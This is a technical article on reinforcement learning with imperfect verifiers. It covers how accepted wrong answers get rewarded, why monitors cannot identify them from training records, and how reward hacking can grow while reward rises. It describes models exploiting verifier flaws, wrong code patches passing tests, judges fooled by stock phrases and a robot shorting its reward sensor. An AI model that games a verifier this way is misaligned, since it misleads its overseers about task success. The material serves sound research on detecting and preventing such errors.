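# Whether training data can reveal which rewarded answers are wrong when the verifier is imperfect

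## Training against an automatic checker, and the mistakes checkers make

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves a language model that has already learned to produce text. The model attempts a problem several times, a computer program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those marked right. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with an answer key. For a coding problem, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. The method is cheap because nobody has to read the attempts. The name comes from the training recipe for Tülu 3, an openly published model, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, popularised the approach with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies on marking errors, reports that most open reasoning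 models now depend on RLVR.

Researchers call the marking program a verifier, and verifiers make mistakes. When a verifier passes a wrong answer, the model earns reward for it, and training makes the model more likely to give similar answers. Training also leaves a record of every prompt, answer and reward, and of every change to the model's parameters. That record is a natural place to look for the verifier's mistakes, though it may not reveal them.

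### One step of training

In a training step, the policy, meaning the model seen as a probability distribution over answers, produces a group of answers to a prompt, often eight. The verifier, written R, gives each answer a reward of 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A widely used algorithm for updating the model from these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

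GRPO grades on a curve. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is the distance between its reward and the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / (std(r_1, …, r_n) + ε)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, n is the size of the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and its effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

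Suppose the tests accept two of eight programs written for one coding problem. One of the two is correct; the other fails on inputs that the tests leave out, so it is an accepted error. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Both accepted programs therefore get an advantage of about +1.73, and the six rejected ones get about −0.58. A perfect verifier would have accepted only the correct program, giving it an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven, including the flawed program, about −0.38. The mistake therefore makes training favor the flawed program instead of discouraging it, and favor the correct one less strongly.

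The formula's only input is the reward, so it cannot distinguish the two accepted programs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) notes the same problem in real training groups of eight answers, where correct and wrong passes in the same group earn the same reward and the advantage carries no signal that separates them. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. More generally, Gupta and Joshi show in an idealised analysis that GRPO raises the probability of success for any 0-or-1 reward. "Success" here means acceptance by the verifier, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including errors.

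### Counting accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use four quantities to keep track of this. Suppose the policy produces 100 answers, and suppose (as never happens in practice) that someone knows the truth about every one:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Rejected | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Acceptance, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, here 60/100 = 0.60. It equals the average reward, since 60 of the answers earn 1 and the rest earn 0. Correctness, p_G, is the probability that an answer is correct, 0.48. The accepted-error probability, p_H, is the probability that an answer is accepted and wrong, 0.12. The error share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong: 12/60, or 0.20, which is p_H divided by p. (Strictly, a sample of 100 only estimates these probabilities.)

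In the table, p = p_G + p_H because the verifier rejected no correct answers. Moya and colleagues assume this so that they can concentrate on wrong answers that pass. Of the four numbers, only p appears on a training dashboard. A policy with 30 wrong answers among its 60 accepted ones would earn the same average reward of 0.60, but its q would be 0.50 instead of 0.20.

### Random and systematic errors

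Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. In one set-up, the verifier gives every wrong answer to an arithmetic problem a 20% chance of reward, with a fresh draw each time. A systematic error depends on some property of the answer or the task. In another set-up, the verifier accepts any response that contains the word "python".

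Errors of the second kind also occur in ordinary software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited four configurations of widely used maths checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that the audit found one that accepts an answer off by one whenever the correct value is 10,000 or more. It would always accept 12,346 when the correct answer is 12,345.

The difference between random and systematic errors matters because a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. The fraction of wrong answers that pass therefore stays constant through training when errors are random, but can rise or fall as the policy changes when they are systematic. Random errors mostly slow learning, while systematic acceptance of wrong answers can stall or ruin it. Checking the same answer twice can reveal random errors, because the verifier will sometimes give a different verdict. This doesn't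 work with a fixed test suite because, as Zhang stresses, the same wrong program passes the same weak tests on every attempt.

### How often verifiers err

Published error rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. If 10 of the 40 rejected answers in the table were actually correct, these false negatives would be 17% of the correct answers (10 of 58), 25% of the rejected answers and 10% of all answers. The 12 accepted errors would be 29% of the wrong answers, 20% of the accepted answers (q) and 12% of all answers (p_H). All six kinds of rate appear in the literature under names like "error rate".

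**Answer-matching rules** mostly err by rejecting correct answers. For example, a rule checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule checkers on model answers to 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and 1,000 of its labels agreed closely with human judgements. On answers from one strong open model, the checkers had a precision above 99%, so q was below 1%, but they accepted only about 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They rejected a larger share of correct answers as the answering model got stronger. On general-science questions, Gupta and Joshi reported that rule checkers accepted between 35% and 58% of correct answers.

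Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by one rule checker were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models both judged it so, and a hand check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it does not mean that the checker rejects 38.5% of correct answers. In the same group's training runs, about 20% of all sampled answers were false negatives.

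Xin's audit needs no labels. It rewrites a correct answer in ways that preserve its meaning by construction, so every rejection is provably a mistake. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. For one default setting, stray whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was meant to handle. These rates measure how brittle the software is, not how often a policy writes answers in the forms that cause failures.

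**Test suites for code** mostly err the other way, by accepting wrong programs. MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang sampled programs from a model not trained on the task and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This figure overestimates q because the extended tests also reject some correct programs. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs in one set of training runs that had passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. The rest failed because the extended tests were defective or used inputs that the task did not allow, or because of conventions and time limits.

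Tests for larger coding tasks also accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair real bugs in open-source projects. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a language model write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug, and the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted at least one. (The survey's figure of 28.5% predates the November 2026 revision, which removes patches found to match the reference fix.) A stronger attacker raised the rate to 57.8%. These rates measure how many tasks have tests that can be exploited, not how many ordinary accepted answers are wrong. Rajan's other measurement is more useful for estimating the latter. It covers 873 patches from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which passed their tests and differed in their text from the reference fix. A language-model review judged 6.9%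 of them wrong, and combining it with a second review gives between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on the method. No person labelled any of the patches.

**Model judges**, language models that read an answer and give a verdict, lean towards accepting. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule checker with a model judge on a model's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500, a standard maths benchmark. The rule checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 correct ones, including 0.028672 where the key had the equal fraction 448/15625. The judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a garbled copy of the question followed by a string of empty answer boxes. Those 168 are 33.6% of all 500 answers, so the percentage is an estimate of p_H, and the judge's q must be higher.

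Judges can do much worse on input designed to fool them. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi report tests in which the "answer" was a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models date from 2024. Gupta and Joshi also note that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

These directions are tendencies, and Gupta and Joshi think that what a verifier checks and who built it predict its errors better than its type does. In Rajan's study, tests written by a language model rejected the known correct patch 61.9% of the time. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what the problem's author meant.

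A bigger problem is that nearly all of these rates come from fixed batches of answers, while in training the answers keep changing. In one experiment outside reinforcement learning, a judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model and 17% from a strong one. Nobody has directly measured how much a similar shift in answers during training affects verifiers with an answer key, so a low error rate at the start is weak evidence of a low error rate later.

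### Identifiability, and three separate questions

If accepted errors are this common, the practical problem is to find them. The statistical concept of identifiability helps here. A quantity is identifiable from some data if the data could, in principle, determine its value. We can show that a quantity is not identifiable by finding two possible truths that give it different values but produce exactly the same data. No analysis of those data can then determine which one holds, and more data of the same kind will not help.

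The group of eight programs already contains such a pair. In one case, accepted program A is correct and accepted program B is wrong; in the other, the reverse is true. The tests give the same marks in both cases, so the advantages and the updated model are also the same. Someone who reads the code may well see which program is broken, but only by using knowledge of the task that the rewards do not supply. Moya and colleagues prove that the same difficulty extends to the complete training record when the verifier is the only source of information about which answers are correct.

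It helps to keep apart three things that one might want to know:

- Whether the verifier is accepting any wrong answers at all. This is detection, and a yes is reason enough to inspect the verifier.
- How many it accepts, meaning the value of p_H or q. This would let an engineer correct a reported score, or decide that the leak is small enough to live with.
- Which accepted answers are wrong. This is identification, and it is what one needs in order to take the reward away from particular answers.

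Knowing which accepted answers are wrong is enough to calculate p_H and q, but knowing p_H and q is not enough to identify the wrong answers. Someone who learns that exactly 12 of the 60 accepted answers in the table are wrong knows p_H and q for that sample, but there are still about 1.4 trillion possible sets of 12. A method can therefore be good at estimating how common wrong answers are and useless for deciding which answers to stop rewarding.

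## Why the training record looks the same whichever accepted answers are wrong

Moya and colleagues formalize the difficulty with the two accepted programs as two theorems, one about detection and one about identification. Both cover everything a training run could log.

### The record and the rival truths

Suppose the prompt is "Write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers", and the verifier runs each program on a few lists, all of odd length. The median of an odd-length list is the middle value after sorting, whichever definition is used, but an even-length list has two middle values, and definitions differ on what its median is. Most textbooks average the two. Some uses need the median to be a member of the list, so they take one of the two. A looser definition allows any number with at least half the list at or below it and at least half at or above it, which includes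 the average and both middle values.

Four programs pass the tests. The last three columns give three possible truths about them, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

| Program | Policy's probability | Reward R | c0: any such number | c1: the average | c2: a list member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: averages the two middle values | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: does the same with a library call | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
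| C: returns the lower middle value | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D: returns the upper middle value | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All other programs | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness, p_G | | | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Accepted-error probability, p_H | | | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Each possible truth is a correctness assignment, a rule c that labels every answer to every prompt as correct or wrong. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so c(x, y) ≤ R(x, y) for every prompt x and answer y. An assignment that satisfies this inequality is compatible with the verifier, and C_R is the set of all compatible assignments. Every compatible assignment labels all rejected answers wrong, but it can label each accepted answer either way. Four accepted programs therefore allow 2⁴ = 16 compatible assignments, and only c0 = R labels all four correct.

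The training record at time t, written L_t, contains the prompts, the sampled answers, the rewards, the parameters, the probabilities, the gradients and anything computable from these. Moya and colleagues define it this broadly so that nobody can blame their result on poor logging. The record's only information about correctness comes from R. A monitor is an algorithm that takes the record as input. A detection monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent, and an identification monitor labels a given accepted answer correct or wrong.

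### Two runs with one record

Imagine training twice on the median prompt. In one run the truth is c0, so all four programs are correct. In the other it is c1, so C and D are accepted errors. Everything else is the same: the prompts, the verifier, the initial parameters, the algorithm and the random numbers.

Both runs start with the same record. At the first step, the same policy and random numbers produce the same eight programs, for example A twice, B, C and D once each, and three that fail. The verifier is a fixed function, so it gives the same five 1s and three 0s. GRPO then computes the same advantages, about +0.77 for each program that passed and −1.29 for each that failed, and makes the same change to the parameters. The second step therefore starts with the same policy and record in both runs, and by induction the records match throughout training.

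The argument works because none of these operations uses correctness as an input. It applies to any training procedure that uses only the record and random numbers, not just GRPO. It also applies to a monitor that sends extra answers to the verifier and chooses each one based on earlier verdicts, since those verdicts also come from R.

Proposition 4.1 follows. The record has the same probability distribution under c0 as under any compatible assignment where the policy sometimes produces accepted errors, so no monitor can distinguish the two. A deterministic monitor gives the same output in both runs. If it raises no alarm, it misses C and D in the c1 run, and if it raises one, the alarm is false in the c0 run.

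A monitor that makes random choices does no better. Give it the same coin flips in both runs and its alarms agree for every sequence of flips, so they also agree on average:

P(alarm when the truth is c1) = P(alarm when the truth is c0)

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. A monitor that catches the errors in 90% of c1 runs also raises an alarm in 90% of c0 runs, where there are no errors to catch. For example, if the monitor looks for sudden jumps in reward, any jump in one run also occurs in the other.

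The induction applies to any two compatible assignments, so we also can't tell from the record how many accepted answers are wrong. Acceptance is 0.70 in every column of the table, while p_H is 0, 0.20 or 0.50. Across all 16 assignments, p_H ranges from 0 to 0.70 and the error share q ranges from 0 to 1. The only limit the record puts on p_H is that it can't exceed p.

### Reversing every label

Suppose the engineer learns from a reliable source that some accepted programs are wrong. That rules out c0 and leaves 15 assignments. The engineer still cannot be sure of the label of any single accepted program (Proposition 4.2).

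The proof starts from an assignment c1 under which the policy produces both correct answers and accepted errors, and builds a second one:

c2(x, y) = R(x, y) − c1(x, y)

For a rejected answer this gives 0 − 0 = 0, so c2 still labels it wrong. For an accepted answer it gives 1 − c1, so c2 reverses the label. The new assignment is therefore compatible with the verifier. It also contains accepted errors, which are the answers that c1 labelled correct. In the table, c2 is the list-member definition, and p_G falls from 0.50 to 0.20 while p_H rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

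Now ask a monitor about program A. The record is the same under c1 and c2, so the monitor's prediction is the same, but A is correct under c1 and wrong under c2. A deterministic monitor is right under exactly one of them. Suppose instead that the monitor answers "correct" with probability r. Its error probability is 1 − r under c1 and r under c2, and the two always add up to 1:

P(error when the truth is c1) + P(error when the truth is c2) = (1 − r) + r = 1

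At least one of the two error probabilities must be 1/2 or more. With r = 0.9, for example, the monitor errs 10% of the time if c1 is true and 90% of the time if c2 is. The lowest error probability that any monitor can guarantee in both cases is 1/2, which it could achieve by ignoring the record and tossing a coin.

The same sum applies to B, C and D. A monitor that labels all four programs therefore makes an average of four mistakes across the two assignments combined, and so an average of at least two under one of them. Moya and colleagues also use the swap to prove that no method that works from the record alone can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without also making correct answers rarer.

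They illustrate the swap with a small simulated problem. It has eight prompts, each with 16 answers in a group G and 16 in a group H, all of which the verifier accepts, and 16 answers that it rejects. The policy starts with a probability of one third on each of the three groups. Ordinary training on the verifier's reward made H more likely and G less likely throughout the recorded period. In this single run, with a single reward curve, correctness fell from the start if the correct answers are those in G and rose from the start if they are those in H.

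More data does not help, because every additional observation passes through the same function R. Longer training, larger groups and more runs with new random numbers all produce records that are equally likely under c1 and c2. The proof concerns a verifier whose errors are not random, so checking program C a thousand times gives a thousand passes.

A new test would help. If the engineer adds the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with an expected output of 2.5, programs C and D fail. But somebody has to decide that 2.5 is the right output and that 2 and 3 are wrong. That decision supplies the missing fact about correctness, which the old verifier's marks could not have supplied.

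### What the proofs leave open

The propositions rule out a uniform guarantee, one that holds under every compatible assignment. As Moya and colleagues state explicitly, they do not show that every monitor fails on every task. For example, a monitor that flags any program returning a list member would be perfect on the median prompt if c1 were true. Good results from a monitor on a benchmark are therefore not evidence against the theorem. They mean that something other than the rewards connected the monitor's signal to correctness on that benchmark. Whether the monitor will work on another task depends on whether that connection holds there too.

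The record includes the text of the answers, so a reader with outside knowledge can sometimes tell which accepted answer is wrong. Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the verifier checks only the last digit, so it accepts both 102 and 112. Anyone who knows arithmetic can see that 112 is wrong. But the assignment that labels 112 correct and 102 wrong still belongs to C_R, because it is consistent with the verifier's rejections. The reader excludes it using arithmetic, which is extra information about correctness. The proof no longer applies once such information excludes one of its two assignments.

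The model itself is a harder case. Its parameters are part of the record, and they come from earlier training on text by people who knew arithmetic. A monitor could ask the model whether 112 is right and would usually get a good answer. The proof holds the initial parameters fixed while the truth varies, so the model gives the same reply under both assignments. That is an odd comparison for arithmetic, since nobody thinks 17 × 6 could have been 112 while every textbook stayed the same. It is less odd for the median prompt, where the model can only guess what the prompt's writer wanted. In both cases, the value of the reply depends on how accurately the earlier training reflected the truth about that kind of question, which the verifier's rewards cannot establish.

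The main objection is that real tasks are never so unconstrained. C_R includes assignments that no sensible person would consider, such as one that labels accepted programs correct or wrong according to whether their length in characters is even. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, raise the same objection to the no free lunch theorems. One of these theorems states that every learning algorithm gets 50% of unseen examples right, averaged over every possible way of assigning them two labels. Goldblum and colleagues reply that almost all of those labellings are random noise, while real ones have structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Using trained neural networks, they compressed the labels to well below their raw length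 for most of the real datasets they tested, which would almost never be possible with random labels.

That is a good reply to theorems that average over all labellings, but Propositions 4.1 and 4.2 involve no average. Each needs only two assignments that nobody can rule out, and in the swap, a preference for simple assignments does not separate the two. Any program that computes c1 can be turned into one that computes c2 by having it also run the verifier and subtract, so given R, the two differ in complexity by at most a small constant. Simplicity is even less useful for detection. Given R, the assignment c = R takes almost no further description, so someone who always chose the simplest compatible assignment could conclude that the verifier makes no mistakes.

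Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found the same pattern when inferring what people want from what they do. Any behavior that fits a person pursuing a goal in a certain way also fits a person pursuing the opposite goal in the opposite way. The two explanations are about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that choosing between them requires assumptions that cannot come from observation alone.

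The objection therefore depends on how often two assignments are both consistent with everything known about a task. This presumably almost never happens for short arithmetic. It does happen for code, where some of the disagreements Zhang found between the original and extended tests were about conventions and disallowed inputs, the same type of dispute as the one about medians. Two assignments can also remain possible in practice when only one is possible in principle. Mathematics determines whether a long proof is valid, but a reader who cannot follow the proof cannot rule out either label.

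The assumption of no false negatives matters less than it may seem. Without it, rejected answers may also be correct, so the set of possible assignments grows. The larger set still contains every pair that the proofs use, and both propositions stand. What changes is the bookkeeping:

p_G = p − p_H + P(correct and rejected)

If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, an acceptance rate of 0.70 on the median prompt means that at most 0.70 of the answers are correct. If it can also reject correct answers, the correct share could be anything from 0 to 1. The second case is more realistic for the answer-matching rules used in maths.

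### The same argument for corrupted rewards

Nine years earlier, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had used a similar swap for reinforcement learning in general. In their model, an agent moves between states and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A corruption function can make the observed reward differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best policy for its actual environment would.

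Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. Every agent's worst-case regret is then at least half the largest regret any agent could suffer. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, where a state's true reward changes from r to 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed reward stays the same. For example, suppose showering and baking cakes both have an observed reward of 1, but the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. In the mirror image, both observed rewards are still 1, but the true reward is 1 for showering and 0 for baking.

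The agent observes the same things in both environments, so it behaves in the same way. The two true rewards add up to 1 at every step. If the agent collects a total of G over t steps in the original, it therefore collects t − G in the mirror. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original, which makes t − m the most that any policy could collect in the mirror. The two regrets are then:

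- in the original, M − G
- in the mirror, (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

They add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the original environment in which M − m is largest gives the theorem. The argument has the same structure as Proposition 4.2, where two error probabilities add up to 1. The swaps differ slightly. Everitt and colleagues let corruption raise or lower the reward of any state, and their mirror image changes the reward of every state, whereas Moya and colleagues assume no false negatives, so their swap has to leave rejected answers unchanged.

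Everitt and colleagues then ask which assumptions would help the agent, such as corruption being rare. Suppose that only two of n states are corrupt, that states with high rewards are common, and that the agent can go to any state and stay there. Suppose also that the agent is Bayesian and treats observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Its average regret can still reach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.99 when n is 100. After exploring, the agent settles on one state, but it could have made the same observations in an environment where that state has the lowest true reward and another state, whose observed reward is low, has a true reward of 1. The agent can know that few states are corrupt without knowing which ones, so the state it settles on may be corrupt.

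An agent can limit the damage from wrong rewards without finding out which ones are wrong. A quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If at most k of N states are corrupt, and the other assumptions hold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/N))², or about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. With four good tiles, its average observed reward was 0.92, but its average true reward was 0.01. A quantilising agent had about the same observed reward and a true reward of 0.77. With only one good tile, its true reward fell to 0.05, so the method relies on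 good options outnumbering corrupt ones. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1, every accepted answer ties for the top reward, so a random choice among them is wrong as often as accepted answers are overall.

Stronger assumptions about the true reward can make it possible to locate the errors exactly. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, a measure of how dissimilar they are that is known in advance. They also assume that corrupt states break this rule more severely than uncorrupted ones. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule and removes the worst until no violations remain. They prove that the removed states are exactly the corrupt ones.

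In one of their tests, on a grid of 25 tiles, two corner tiles worth 6 displayed a reward of 11. An agent trained on the displayed rewards earned 48 in true reward per episode. With the detection algorithm it earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed 1.8 times as many episodes. The algorithm uses only observed rewards, so two sets of true rewards that produce the same observations can't both satisfy its assumptions. A similar assumption about answers would require a distance on which correct and wrong answers are always far apart. Such a distance looks hard to define for programs, because changing one character can break a correct solution.

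### Reports from elsewhere

The more general remedy in Everitt and colleagues, which they call decoupled feedback, is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. Suppose there are two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt, meaning that reports received there may be false. In each state, the agent receives reports about both. If the reports received in both states give state 1 a reward of 0 and state 2 a reward of 1, those must be the true rewards, because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

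In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about state 1 only in state 1 and about state 2 only in state 2. It makes the same observations, 0 and 1, but three truths remain possible:

- neither state is corrupt, and the rewards are 0 and 1
- state 1 is corrupt, and both rewards are 1
- state 2 is corrupt, and both rewards are 0

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that at most k states are corrupt, and that the agent receives reports on each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2k different states. Then the agent can learn the true reward function in finite expected time, and the average regret of the Bayesian agent that failed before shrinks to zero. This works because a report from a safe state is right, and because at most k of the 2k + 1 or more reports from other states are false, so the majority is right. Ordinary reinforcement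 learning provides only one report per state, from the state itself, so it meets the condition only if every state is known to be safe or none is corrupt.

The theorem suits faulty sensors, where an error depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. A verifier's systematic errors depend instead on the answer being tested. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) study an agent that draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to score the other. They assume that any tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about, so that amount cancels out of the average update and the agent learns as if nobody had tampered. The error doesn't cancel if it depends on the action being scored. A test suite without even-length lists passes program C whatever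 else the model has just written, so asking about C at another time gives the same result.

The requirement of more than 2k reports applies more naturally to several verifiers. If more than 2k of them judge every answer, and at most k are wrong about any one answer, the majority verdict is always correct. But k is hard to know, and agreement among the verifiers cannot establish it, because verifiers that share a mistake also agree. For example, program C would pass ten test suites if they all lacked even-length lists. Similarly, Everitt and colleagues note that without a limit on corruption, an agent with decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The counterpart of a safe state is a trusted audit, such as asking the person who wrote the prompt whether program C is what they wanted.

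## How wrong answers can spread while reward rises

If the verifier accepts some wrong answers, a model can get worse while its average reward rises. Average reward usually rises during training, and this is normally a sign that the run is working. Moya and colleagues work out when the model gets worse despite rising reward, and what makes accepted errors grow faster than correct answers. Their formulas use the true labels, so the training record alone is not enough to evaluate them.

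### Gradient flow

Real training changes the parameters in small jumps, each based on a handful of sampled answers. This makes exact statements difficult, so Moya and colleagues study an idealised version, gradient flow, in which the parameters θ move continuously in the direction that raises average reward fastest:

θ̇ = g_R

The dot means the rate of change over training time. The vector g_R is the gradient of the average reward, computed over every possible answer instead of a sample of eight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idealisation, on the grounds that language models often train with small learning rates.

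Under gradient flow, average reward never falls, because it rises at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, ṗ = ‖g_R‖². But average reward is the sum of correctness and accepted errors, p = p_G + p_H, and the two need not both rise. An increase of 0.05 in average reward could come from a 0.05 increase in correctness, or from a 0.12 increase in accepted errors and a 0.07 decrease in correctness.

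Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that produces only accepted answers gets the maximum reward, whether it always gives the same answer or spreads its probability over many. They study the loss of variety among correct answers and assume the verifier is right. But the proof depends only on whether the verifier accepts the answers, so it also applies to a policy that always gives the same wrong answer, if the verifier accepts it.

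### When correctness falls

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "hackable" if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms, but the proxy rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

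There are almost always two policies where one earns more reward but is correct less often. Skalse and colleagues show that, if every policy is allowed, the only exceptions are when reward and correctness rank all policies in the same order or when one of them is constant. This matters for a training run only if the run moves from the more correct policy to the one that earns more reward. Proposition 3.1 of Moya and colleagues gives the condition for this to happen.

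Correct answers are the accepted answers that are not errors, so p_G = p(1 − q). Differentiating gives

ṗ_G = (1 − q)·ṗ − p·q̇

The first term is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers, and the second is the correctness lost because a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain:

p·q̇ > (1 − q)·ṗ

The policy with an acceptance of 0.60 and an error share of 0.20 has a correctness of 0.48. If acceptance rises to 0.61 and the error share rises to 0.21, correctness rises slightly, to 0.482. If acceptance rises to 0.61 but the error share rises to 0.22, correctness drops to 0.476. The error share grows in both cases, so its growth alone does not mean that the model is getting worse at the task.

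The proposition is that a run contains a pair of the kind Skalse and colleagues describe if and only if the inequality holds at some moment. If correctness is falling at some moment, the parameters must be moving, so the gradient is not zero and reward is rising. Both trends last for at least a brief interval, and the policies at the start and end of that interval are the pair. Conversely, if correctness is lower at a later time than at an earlier one, it must have been falling at some moment in between.

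### What makes the error share grow

Proposition 3.2 explains what determines the direction of q. It uses the log odds z = log(p_H / p_G), which rise and fall with q. Their rate of change compares the proportional growth of the two groups:

ż = ṗ_H / p_H − ṗ_G / p_G

If accepted errors grow by 3% while correct answers grow by 2%, the error share rises.

Each group of answers has a score: the gradient of the logarithm of the group's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. Write s_G for the score of the correct answers, s_H for the accepted errors and s_N for the rejected answers. Moya and colleagues show that

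ż = p(1 − p) · [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The factor p(1 − p) is positive whenever the verifier accepts some answers and rejects others, so whether the error share grows depends only on the sign of the bracket.

The second term in the bracket is the "hack bias". Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so each update favors them more as that share grows. The term is never negative, and it creates a feedback loop because a larger q increases it if the scores stay the same.

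The first term, the "correctness-to-hack leakage", measures whether the direction that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers. In the median example, if averaging is right, then program C, which returns the lower middle value, is an accepted error. If most rejected programs forget to sort the list, training pushes the policy towards sorting and picking out the middle. Program C does little else, so it might gain more than a correct program that also handles even lengths, which would make the leakage positive. If the rejected programs mostly return a single element from the wrong position, moving away from them may also move the policy away from program C. The leakage would then be negative, and it can outweigh the hack bias.

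### A prompt with three answers

Moya and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. The policy has one adjustable number per answer, a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Under gradient flow the logits change at these rates:

- correct answer: p_G(1 − p)
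- accepted error: p_H(1 − p)
- rejected answer: −p(1 − p)

If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.1 for the correct answer, 0.8 for the wrong answer the verifier accepts and 0.1 for the answer it rejects, their logits change at rates of 0.01, 0.08 and −0.09, respectively. Both accepted answers earn a reward of 1, but the wrong one's logit rises eight times as fast because the policy produces that answer eight times as often.

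An answer gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit. Here the average rate is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.08 − 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.056. The correct answer's logit rises at only 0.01, so its probability falls at a rate of 0.1 × (0.056 − 0.01) = 0.0046, even though the verifier always rewards it.

The first column of numbers below is this case. The second starts with fewer accepted errors, and the third is the first case with the labels "correct" and "wrong" exchanged:

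| | Mostly accepted errors | Fewer accepted errors | First case, labels exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_G, p_H, p_N | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Error share, q | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Rate of acceptance, ṗ | 0.0146 | 0.0896 | 0.0146 |
| Rate of accepted errors, ṗ_H | 0.0192 | 0.0704 | −0.0046 |
| Rate of correctness, ṗ_G | −0.0046 | 0.0192 | 0.0192 |

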